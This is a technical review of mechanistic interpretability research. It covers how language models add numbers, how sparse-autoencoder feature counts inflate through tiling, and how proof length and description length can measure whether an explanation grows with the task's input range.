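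*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports signs of where Llama-3-8B-Instruct might handle carries. By layer 19, a simple classifier could detect carries at each of the three digit positions from the model's activity with nearly 100% accuracy.

To test their suggestion that heuristic neurons are fragments of these circuits, Baeumel and colleagues examined the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit position in each of ten layers. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The second neuron's rule can be described equally well as a range or as a hundreds digit of 9. They describe the study as small and qualitative, and it does not show what share of the heuristic neurons fit the pattern.

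The number of rules grows in proportion to n if each rule covers a range of fixed width. If the rules instead belong to digit circuits, ten values per digit are enough, and the explanation would grow like log n, as in column addition with one copy of the circuit per digit. Carries would not change this, because each digit passes at most one carry to the next.

This prediction assumes that the pattern continues beyond three digits, but the study covers only one range. Three circuits occupy about 60% of a layer, so separate circuits of the same size would fill it at five digits, although many of the selected neurons probably have little effect on the answer.

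Waves matter more in some models than in others. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which writes answers one digit at a time, and found 22 directions that control its answers to two-digit sums and differences. Swapping only the 11 most wave-like directions achieved 23% of the effect of swapping all 22, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B. Growth predicted from waves may therefore not apply to Gemma4-12B.

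The same experiments suggest that a model can work out a number before it writes the digits. Juan and colleagues identified 13 directions that barely affect the digit the model is about to write. When they swapped the activity along these directions between two numbers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to match the other number in 77.6% of cases. But Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons sensitive to the units digit in Gemma 2 9B while it was writing the hundreds digit. Both results would follow if these models prepare only one digit ahead, because the second digit of a two-digit answer comes right after the first, while the units digit comes two places after the hundreds digit.

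### Why 28 neurons and 3,200 neurons can both be right

Feucht and colleagues explain most of one layer's contribution to addition with 28 neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues used 3,200 for each operator. The simplest difference is that the 3,200 neurons are spread over 16 layers, with 200 in each. Nikankin and colleagues chose 200 because it was sufficient, not because it was the smallest possible number. Naganna and colleagues found 784 addition neurons shared across several ways of writing a problem, an average of 49 per layer.

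Layer 18 computes the sum, but the model still has to turn it into a high score for one particular token, and many of the 3,200 neurons probably do this. Yan found that a classifier could identify the sum almost perfectly from layer 19 onwards, though it only had to choose among ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, which is easier than reading off an arbitrary number. The correct token became the model's top prediction later, between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a similar order in GPT-J, where the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the sum and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the score of the answer.

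Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons across 16 layers, and 2,600 of them are in the 13 layers after layer 18. One of these, in layer 24, responds to results between 150 and 180. A range rule describes this neuron better than a single wave does. A wave is above half its height for a third of its period, so a wave with a peak 30 wide would have a period of about 90 and would also peak near 75 and 255. The model may therefore compute sums with waves and then use many narrower rules to select the token. In that case, the number of neurons could grow slowly in layer 18 and faster in later layers as the range widens.

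The studies also used different ranges, slightly different models and different tests. Feucht and colleagues used 10,000 sums in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues covered about nine times as many in Llama3-8B. Feucht and colleagues removed neurons from a single layer, so all the other layers could help produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the unselected neurons in all 16 layers with their averages, so the answer depended far more on the selected neurons. A circuit that passes this stricter test will naturally be larger.

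### Failure on longer numbers

If addition with waves were a general algorithm, a model with good number representations should add longer numbers than it saw in training. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested this by training several models on sums up to a certain length and then giving them longer ones. One group received only ordinary text. For another group, they added waves with periods that are powers of ten to each number's representation, and trained the models to encode facts about the answer, such as its length and carries, in a form that a simple classifier can read.

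The added number training greatly improved the representations in Llama-3.2-1B. In tests on operands below 1,000, a classifier could identify the last digit of the sum from the model's activity 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 10%. But accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. The table shows the percentage of sums that each model answered correctly:

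| Model and longest operands in training | Training | Familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | With number training | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | With number training | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| | With column labels | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
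| | With number training | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The column labels show which digits belong to the same column, but not how to add or carry. On the longest sums, they helped more than number training did, so part of the difficulty seems to be lining up the digits.

The representations also improved unevenly, remaining weak at the longer periods that longer numbers require. A classifier could identify the last two digits of the sum together only 9.6% of the time, up from 1.4%. Barman and colleagues conclude only that better access to numerical information is not enough for reliable addition of longer numbers, but their tests do not separate failures to represent those numbers from failures to apply the procedure.

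Telling a model the procedure does not solve the problem either. Barman and colleagues gave larger models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step, with the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning mode switched off. As the operands grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to zero. Even at five digits, Qwen3-32B carried out the steps correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct answers, so it must often have reached the answer in some other way.

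A network can fail suddenly beyond its trained range even if its explanation grows slowly within that range. Suppose a network has a separate copy of the column procedure for each digit. Training on 15-digit numbers would give it 15 copies, and the explanation would grow only as log n over the trained range. At 16 digits, the network would fail because it has no copy for the 16th column, just as a collection of range rules would fail beyond its last range. A low exponent within the trained range is therefore evidence of a compact mechanism, but not of a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

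## Counting learned features, and why the count can inflate

A network's architecture fixes how many neurons it has, but the number of features depends partly on the researcher who looks for them. A sparse autoencoder, the usual tool for finding them, approximates a list of numbers x from inside the network as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

The feature directions d are the same for every input, while the activations f vary with the input, are never negative and are usually zero. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus λ times the sum of the activations. The researcher chooses the dictionary size K and the penalty strength λ before training.

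In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) mentions a dictionary with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the calculation. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, which can make an explanation much shorter. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model completes an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer. However, the shorter explanation may be less faithful, because the network may actually repeat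 the step in each layer.

### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to study how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers below 100. Their largest dictionary for this model had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Researchers found two sets of features working in parallel when the network adds 36 + 59. In one set, a feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Features in the other set respond to approximate size, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and indicate a sum near 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

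To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6. The answer went from 95 to 98, so only its last digit changed. Suppressing the features for approximate size had little effect on the last-digit features.

The feature for 6 and 9 is one entry in the table, but it is active in many kinds of text besides ordinary sums. In one citation, the publication year was 1995, the sum of the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's first volume, 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

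The network needs such a table because a single feature can't detect a particular sum directly. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, and is active when the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, their totals have a positive sum. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one must also activate the feature, although neither equals 5. Features for particular pairs avoid this problem by providing an intermediate step.

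There are 100 ordered pairs of last digits, or 55 if one feature covers both orders. This number is the same for any range of operands. The number of size features depends on what they respond to. If each covers a range of ten numbers, a complete set would have these sizes:

| Features | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of last digits | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Approximate size of the sum | 20 | 200 | 1/2 |
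| Approximate sizes of both operands | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

The total for the first two rows grows from 120 features to 300, a fitted exponent of 0.20. Including the third row raises the totals to 220 and 10,300, and the exponent to 0.84. Haiku has some features of the third kind, which are the same as the boxes in bag (a). It may not need a complete set of them, because a feature that is active whenever the sum exceeds some threshold avoids the problem with pairs, and two thresholds define a range.

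Haiku also has features for the last two digits of the sum, such as one for sums ending in 95. That feature would work equally well for 195 and 295, so the size features could be ten times coarser and the total number of features would grow more slowly. The researchers tested only numbers below 100, so all these exponents are projections.

Counting all the features involved gives a much larger total. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the researchers list 2,931 features that are prominent on the 10,000 sums, or one for every three or four sums. They did not select these features for a fixed level of faithfulness, and many may have little effect on the answer. They also say the features may not be the most economical way to divide up the calculation. Some of the roughly periodic ones could be by-products of the waves that language models use to represent numbers.

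### Many features along one curve

A clearer case of many features describing one simple object comes from predicting where lines will end in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of how many characters have appeared since the last line break, and they found ten features that represent this count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two features are active together.

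They then averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Changing the activity within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

Researchers call this arrangement tiling, because each feature covers a short stretch of the curve. The number of tiles depends on the curve's length and how finely the dictionary divides it. If neighbouring counts must stay a fixed distance apart, the curve gets longer in proportion to n. Here the input is a single number, so N equals n, and the number of fixed-width tiles would grow with an exponent of 1, like a lookup table. In Haiku, the tiles get wider at higher counts. If their width grew in proportion to the count, the number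 of tiles would grow only as log n.

The mechanism that uses the curve can stay the same as the range widens. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model must compare the character count with the line width, which lies on a second curve. Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head whose weights rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The same rotation works for all line widths. The model combines about three such heads with different offsets, because one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

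Describing the same comparison in terms of features requires a list of how strongly each character-count feature interacts with each line-width feature. With ten features of each kind, the list has 100 entries, and with twenty of each, it has 400. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". Someone who counted these interactions over wider ranges could therefore see steady growth while the network kept using the same few rotations.

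Counting the curve as a single part ignores how complicated the curve is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the number of bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They warn that counting entities can treat very simple and very complex objects as equal. Listing the 150 points of Haiku's curve in six dimensions takes 900 numbers, while the directions of the ten features take 60. So the features are the shorter description, unless a formula can generate the curve. A sum of waves comes close to doing so, explaining at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

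### Whether larger dictionaries add more tiles

Suppose the activity lies on a circle of radius 1. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce every point exactly with four features, pointing right, left, up and down. It needs two for each axis because activations can't be negative. But training also penalizes the total activation, which favors using more features. With four features, the total is highest halfway between neighboring directions, where two features each need an activation of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced features, the highest total for the same circle falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01.

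In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept improving slightly up to dozens of features. They worry mainly that tiling uses up features that could otherwise represent rarer properties. They simulated activity with one very common curve and many simple on-off properties. When extra tiles kept reducing the loss, but only slowly, a dictionary of 100 million features represented just 3 million distinct properties, and nearly all the other features were tiles on the curve.

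This result depends on the shape of the activity. When the researchers also varied the points' distance from the centre, which corresponds to how strongly a property is present, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, but leave open whether real dictionaries inflate. In dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they did not find the large groups of nearly parallel features that heavy tiling would produce, though some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with an almost identical neighbour. In the one they examined, the neighbours were never active, and many of the features that were active responded to single digits or letters.

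Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence against runaway tiling, at least for character counts. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar stretches. There was some splitting, however. Three features covered the same stretch, from about 20 to 45 characters, but differed in which line widths activated them most.

Other evidence suggests that dictionaries use more features than a curve requires. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as temperatures, colours and years. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how well those features reproduced the curve or surface. The fit kept improving well after the features outnumbered the dimensions, then levelled off. This shows that the count is too high at the dictionary sizes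 they used, but not that it keeps rising with dictionary size.

When the inputs were calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some features that repeat every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carry information about the decade. If each digit and each decade had one feature, a century would need 20 features, ten for the digits and ten for the decades, and a millennium would need 110, ten for the digits and 100 for the decades. Over that tenfold increase in range, the number of features would grow as the number of years raised to the power 0.74.

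The feature count depends on the sparsity setting as well as the dictionary's size. In an artificial test, Bhalla and colleagues kept the dictionary at 512 features and changed only how many could be active at once. With about four active, a small group of features covered each curve or surface. With fewer, each shape broke into fragments, and with more, many redundant features responded to the same point. A researcher could therefore get three different counts from the same activity without changing the dictionary's size.

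Geometry still influences the count when the reconstruction error is held constant. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 dictionaries from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. In each layer, the error fell roughly as a power of dictionary size, but the power differed between layers, and the shape of the activity helped predict it. In tests on artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell, and curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

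Small differences in this power have large effects on the count. Halving the error takes 32 times as many features if the error falls as K^(−0.2), and about 1,000 times as many if it falls as K^(−0.1). A wider range of inputs could change the shape of the activity and so greatly increase the number of features needed for a given error, even if the network applied no new rules.

### One feature for every input

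In the extreme case, a dictionary has a separate feature for every input. Each input activates only its own feature and the reconstruction is perfect, but the explanation is a lookup table. A researcher who judged dictionaries only by reconstruction error and sparsity would rate this one the best.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey propose judging a dictionary by its description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the network's activity with it. If L features are active on an input, each activation takes B bits, and the dictionary has K features, the cost per input is at most about

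L · (B + log₂ K) bits

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify which features are active, and it grows with the size of the dictionary. For a typical GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per activation, the two terms together come to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the network's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens would have 50,257^128 features, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. At 2,006 bits, the typical dictionary still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin than the reported figure implies, and unlike the other two methods it reproduces the activity only approximately.

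They tested the method on images of handwritten digits by comparing dictionaries with equal reconstruction error. Large, very sparse dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while small, dense ones had features for tiny fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

The method can also discourage unnecessary splitting. Suppose one feature marks sums whose first number ends in 6, and another marks sums whose second number ends in 9. Each is active on 10% of sums. A third feature could take over the 1% of sums where both conditions hold, leaving the first two for the remaining cases. This lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so sparsity alone favours the split. But saying which features are active takes slightly more bits, 0.95 instead of 0.94 per sum. If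 both conditions held on 8% of sums instead of 1%, the third feature would reduce the cost to 0.69 bits. (Haiku's own feature for 6 and 9 is not redundant in this way, because it also indicates that the answer ends in 5.)

The formula leaves out the size of the dictionary itself, which Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as a constant that becomes negligible on a large dataset. That is reasonable for 25,000 features and billions of tokens, but not for a dictionary that gains a feature with every new input.

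For addition, including the bits needed to store the features reverses which dictionary needs fewer bits. The table above lists 220 features for n = 100, with one from each row active on every sum. By the formula, they need 44 bits per sum, while a lookup table with one feature for each of the 10,000 sums needs only 20. But in a network as wide as GPT-2, storing each feature's direction at 7 bits per number takes another 5,376 bits. Spread over the 10,000 sums, this adds 118 bits per sum for the 220 features and 5,376 for the lookup table, for totals of about 160 and 5,400.

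Even this correction depends on counting each sum once. If every sum appeared more than about 220 times in the data, the table would again be the shorter description, because the space needed to store it would be divided among so many examples.

The total number of bits also can't be used directly as explanation size, S. The bits that specify which features are active for each input grow in proportion to N, even if the dictionary never changes, so a general algorithm would have an exponent of about 1. Only the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, measured over distinct inputs at a fixed error, can show whether a wider range requires more parts.

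Minimising description length also doesn't remove the tiling problem as long as every feature is a single direction. It can lead to ten tiles instead of 150 separate entries, but not to a curve, because a curve isn't among the available parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest dictionaries that group features into trees or into subspaces of several dimensions, which could represent a curve's six dimensions as one unit. They used description length only to choose among dictionaries they had already trained, so a researcher would have to train these alternatives before comparing them.

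## Proof length as a measure of explanation size

All the counts so far depend on which parts a researcher decides to count. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by how much computation it saves. They turn the explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, such as 95%. They prove on paper that the bound holds for any weights. Explanation size, S, is then the number of arithmetic steps the program takes.

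A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy without needing an explanation, but its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. A program that never runs the network can return 0%, which is always a valid lower bound on accuracy. Running the network on half the inputs proves a lower bound of about half the accuracy. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), Gross calls the line between these two extremes the baseline of "no understanding". An explanation has some value if it leads to a program that proves the same bound in fewer steps than this baseline. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it doesn't matter how researchers found the explanation.

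This test is stricter than mean ablation, because a proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. Researchers who leave a part unexplained must therefore either compute it, which makes the proof longer, or accept a weaker bound. Proof length includes only the steps needed to check the proof, not the time spent studying the network.

### Finding the largest of k numbers

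Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The operand range n (also the vocabulary size here) is 64 and the sequence length k is 4, so the domain size N = n^k is about 16.8 million sequences. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and the networks are right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, and copies whatever it attends to. If a sequence contains 40 and 43, for example, 43 gets about 40 times as much attention. The last number in the sequence also has a small direct effect on the answer.

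The first of the shorter proofs uses little more than the fact that attention takes a weighted average. The program checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence (17, 42, 5, 30), the simplified versions include (17, 42, 17, 30) and (5, 42, 5, 30). Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simplified versions, it is also right on the original. There are about n³ such trios, so they call this the cubic proof. The program assumes the worst order of the numbers to avoid trying every order.

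The sub-cubic proofs do not go through the trios. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program treats them as a group and assumes the most damaging member is present. If the network would still be right, the program counts every sequence the group covers as correct. Otherwise it counts them all as wrong, including those the network gets right.

More detailed knowledge can improve a bound while adding almost nothing to the proof's length. At several points, the program must find the lowest value of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can vary only two quantities at a time. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid bound, but one that is lower than necessary, because each minimum may use a different y. If g depends mostly on y, moving g's average over z into the first term gives a tighter bound, because f and that average must then use the same y. This step raises the proved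 accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

In the table below, d = 32 is the number of values the network keeps for each token. Gross and colleagues round the step counts to the nearest power of 2. The last column comes from dividing the highest exponent of n by four, because N = n⁴.

| Proof | Steps grow as | Steps | Accuracy proved | α as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | n^(k+1) · k · d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 1.25 |
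| Cubic | n³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 0.75 |
| Sub-cubic | n²k² + n²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 0.5 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | n²k² + n²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 0.5 |
| Simplified attention | n²k² + nd² + n²d | 2²² | 67.5% | 0.5 |
| Simplified attention, cheapest version | n²k² + nd + n²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 0.5 |

Even the null explanation has an exponent above 1 in this unit, because each run of the network has to score n possible answers.

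The last two proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. This reduces the computation needed for the attention part when n is large, but the total hardly changes, because the program still has to compute the full table of which answers each copied number makes more likely. Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to bound that table.

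Noise was also a problem. Subtracting the effect of size from the attention weights left a remainder that looked random and barely affected the answers. But to prove that this remainder is harmless, a program must either multiply out the remaining matrices or assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way. The version that needs the least computation relies more on such assumptions, which is why its bound is so low. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually higher for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone.

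Gross and colleagues also count the unexplained numbers that each proof takes from the network. The proof that runs the network on every sequence takes 2³⁰, one score for each of the 64 answers on each of the 16.8 million sequences. These scores form the network's complete lookup table. The cubic proof takes about 2¹⁴, most of them in three tables of 64 by 64 numbers.

### Comparing sizes at equal tightness

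The formulas give an exponent without training any new networks. However, they don't show whether the bound stays equally tight as the range widens. To find out, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences or larger numbers:

| k | n | Sequences, N | Running every sequence | Cubic proof | Sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2²⁴ | 2⁴⁷ steps | 2²⁵ steps, 95.3% | 2²¹ steps, 70.2% |
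| 5 | 64 | 2³⁰ | 2⁵⁴ steps | 2²⁶ steps, 94.1% | 2²² steps, 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁸⁶ steps | 2²⁸ steps, 91.4% | 2²³ steps, 67.4% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹²⁰ | 2¹⁴⁸ steps | 2²⁹ steps, 88.4% | 2²⁴ steps, 56.1% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁷⁰ | 2⁹⁶ steps | 2³¹ steps, 88.2% | 2²⁴ steps, 62.2% |

At k = 20, running the model on every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

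The exponent α depends on how the domain grows, so a single exponent in N doesn't fully describe how this explanation grows. From k = 4 to k = 20, the number of steps in the cubic proof grows by a factor of 16 and N by a factor of 2⁹⁶, so α is 0.04. Doubling n at k = 10 multiplies the number of steps by 8 and N by 2¹⁰, so α is 0.3. The exponents differ because a larger n adds many new trios of numbers, while longer sequences add none.

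Both exponents also understate the growth in proof length, because the bounds weaken as k grows. The networks' true accuracy is still 99.5% at k = 20, but the cubic proof certifies only 88.4%, compared with 95.3% at k = 4. Closing this gap by running uncertified sequences one at a time would take about 2¹⁴⁴ steps. A better explanation might close it in far fewer, but the 16-fold growth doesn't include those extra steps.

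A fair comparison holds the bound fixed. At k = 4, proving a bound of 70.2% by running individual sequences would take about 10¹⁴ steps, while the sub-cubic proof takes about 2 million, nearly 50 million times fewer. The cubic proof reaches a bound of 95.3% in about 4 million times fewer steps than running sequences would need for that bound. The sub-cubic proof is shorter and gives the larger reduction, but it is the better explanation only if a bound of 70% is good enough.

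Random testing takes much less computation than any of these proofs if certainty isn't required. By a standard statistical bound, about 26,500 random sequences are enough to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. That number is the same for every N, so the exponent is 0 even though sampling requires no understanding of the network. Proof length is informative only because a proof must cover inputs that nobody has tested. When Filan suggested sampling parts of the calculation instead of bounding them all, Gross welcomed the idea and proposed using proofs for the structured parts of a network and sampling for the noise.

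### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The networks in this first study had no MLP, which made the proofs easier. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the main calculation in the MLP of Pizza networks, which are modular-addition transformers that spread their attention evenly. The networks in this paper have 512 neurons and add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what the MLP produces, but checked it by running the network on every pair of inputs.

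Most neurons work mainly with one frequency. At that frequency, let s be half the angle of the sum a + b, and t the angle of a candidate answer c. If a neuron reads its input with phase φᵢ, Yip and colleagues found that it writes its output with a phase of almost exactly 2φᵢ. Apart from a factor that scales all these neurons equally, their total contribution to the score of c is

Σ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(t + 2φᵢ)

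where wᵢ is the neuron's weight. This is the usual way to estimate the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with width wᵢ and the height of the curve at φᵢ. The exact area, taken over a full turn of φ, is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2s − t)

Since 2s is the angle of a + b, the area is largest when c is the correct answer.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear part, which contributes no area, and an absolute-value part. The curve for the absolute-value part is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the gap between it and the top of a rectangle is at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up these gaps gives one bound for all pairs, in time proportional to the number of neurons plus n, without running the network on any of the 59² = 3,481 pairs.

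The main network they studied uses four frequencies. Errors in the table are fractions of the average size of the area:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved upper bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Estimating every area as zero would give an error of 1, so any bound below 1 is informative. The proved bounds are still 10 to 16 times the true errors, mainly because overlaps between rectangles in one place partly cancel gaps in another, and Yip and colleagues know of no way to account for this cancellation in the bounds with little computation.

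Using more rectangles makes the proof longer and the bound tighter. If m neurons are evenly spaced, each rectangle is 2π/m wide and adds an error of at most (2π/m)²/2, so the total error is at most 2π²/m. Doubling the number of neurons therefore doubles the checking work and halves the error bound. With 128 neurons, a quarter of the network, the bound would be about 0.18 on the table's scale. The actual bounds are weaker because the trained neurons are less evenly spaced and their output phases are not exactly double their input phases.

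In a network of fixed width, the number of steps grows no faster than n, so α is at most 1/2. But the number of frequencies also grows, roughly as the logarithm of n, which leaves fewer neurons for each frequency. The proved error would then rise, so an exponent of 1/2 would not describe proofs of equal tightness.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, every neuron wrote the same main frequency that it read, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. Of the other 51, 27 had fewer than ten neurons that broke this pattern. The 100 networks used 358 frequencies. For 295 of these, or 82%, the true errors were all below 0.1, and the median proved bound was 0.47 on the table's scale. For 99% of the 295, the bound was better than estimating the area as zero.

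The result bounds one part of the calculation rather than the network's accuracy. It leaves out the linear part of the ReLU, the constants added to each neuron's input, and the signals that bypass the MLP. Including them would probably lengthen the proof or weaken the bound. The linear part affects the scores, partly compensating for pairs on which the absolute-value part works badly.

### Other groups and language models

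Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements in which every step can be undone. Another example is applying two rotations or reflections of a square in sequence. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross wrote proofs for networks trained on such operations. Gross says in Filan's interview that the proofs have two parts. The first uses symmetry to show that a network with idealised weights always gives the right answer. The second bounds the difference between the idealised and the trained weights, using much the same matrix calculations as the largest-of-k proofs. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the more detailed explanation in this work gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

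Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to generate them automatically with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. The proof lists the active features for every input and uses them to predict the network's final activity. It then bounds the prediction's error one layer at a time. An error from one layer can grow in the next. If each of four layers could triple it, an error in the first layer's input could grow 81-fold.

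Interactions between features inside neurons add further error. The proof treats each neuron as responding only to its strongest feature on a given input and counts everything else as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80%, while reconstruction error rose by 20%.

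Even so, the method gives informative bounds only within single MLP layers. Gross had predicted in 2025 that whole-model bounds would almost certainly be worthless unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were inputs. With that many features, the explanation would be close to a lookup table. Even if the bounds were tight, the proof would grow in proportion to N, as description length does, because it would list the active features for every input. Any saving would come from skipping most of the network's calculation on each input, which lowers the constant but not the exponent.

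In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) define separate measures of an explanation's faithfulness and complexity. They also restructure a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. Two versions can therefore differ in size without differing in accuracy, which avoids one of the difficulties in comparing proofs.

### The list of weights or the full calculation

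Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, thinks it is too early to debate the trade-off between an explanation's length and its precision. In Bushnaq's analogy, someone trying to understand how GPT-4 can talk is like a 17th-century scholar wondering how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to learn how engines work, and a description of every plate and cable would not help much.

Gross argues that such comparisons should measure compression against the network's full trace, the record of every calculation it performs on every input, rather than against its list of weights. Each largest-of-four network has 8,320 weights, while its trace over all sequences takes about 2⁴⁷ steps. The sub-cubic proof, at 2²¹ steps, is about 250 times as long as the list of weights but 67 million times shorter than the trace. An explanation can have more parts than the network and still compress the trace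 if only a few of those parts are active on each input.

Measuring growth requires this baseline. The list of weights completely describes the network and has the same length for every range of inputs. If the list counted as an explanation, α would be 0 for every network, including one that stores a lookup table.

The main reply is that a full explanation may still be about as large as the network. Explaining a ten-terabyte model might take ten terabytes, since much of what the model has learned could be arbitrary facts that can't be described more briefly. Even if human concepts made the explanation a hundred times shorter, it would be as long as 100,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*. This is compatible with Gross's argument, because the explanation could still be far shorter than the trace. A small part of the explanation might be enough for some purposes, such as detecting one kind of behaviour.

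However, growth would be hard to see if a large part of the proof had a fixed length. A proof about a particular network normally requires reading the network's weights, which takes at least 8 billion steps for Llama-3.1-8B at any range. Suppose the steps specific to addition grew in proportion to N, from 10 million at n = 100 to 1 billion at n = 1,000. The total would rise by only about 12%, so the researchers would fit an exponent of 0.03 instead of 1 unless they counted the addition steps separately.

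## What a measured exponent can and cannot show

Suppose researchers widen a task until it covers a thousand times as many inputs, and the explanation needs hardly any new parts. The obvious conclusion is that the network runs a general algorithm. If the explanation had grown a thousandfold instead, the obvious conclusion would be that the network stores a table. Both conclusions depend on four premises:

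1. The size of a lookup table grows in proportion to N.
2. The length of a general algorithm stays below some fixed limit.
3. The number of parts that researchers count tracks the size of the shortest explanation.
4. The trend continues beyond the tested range.

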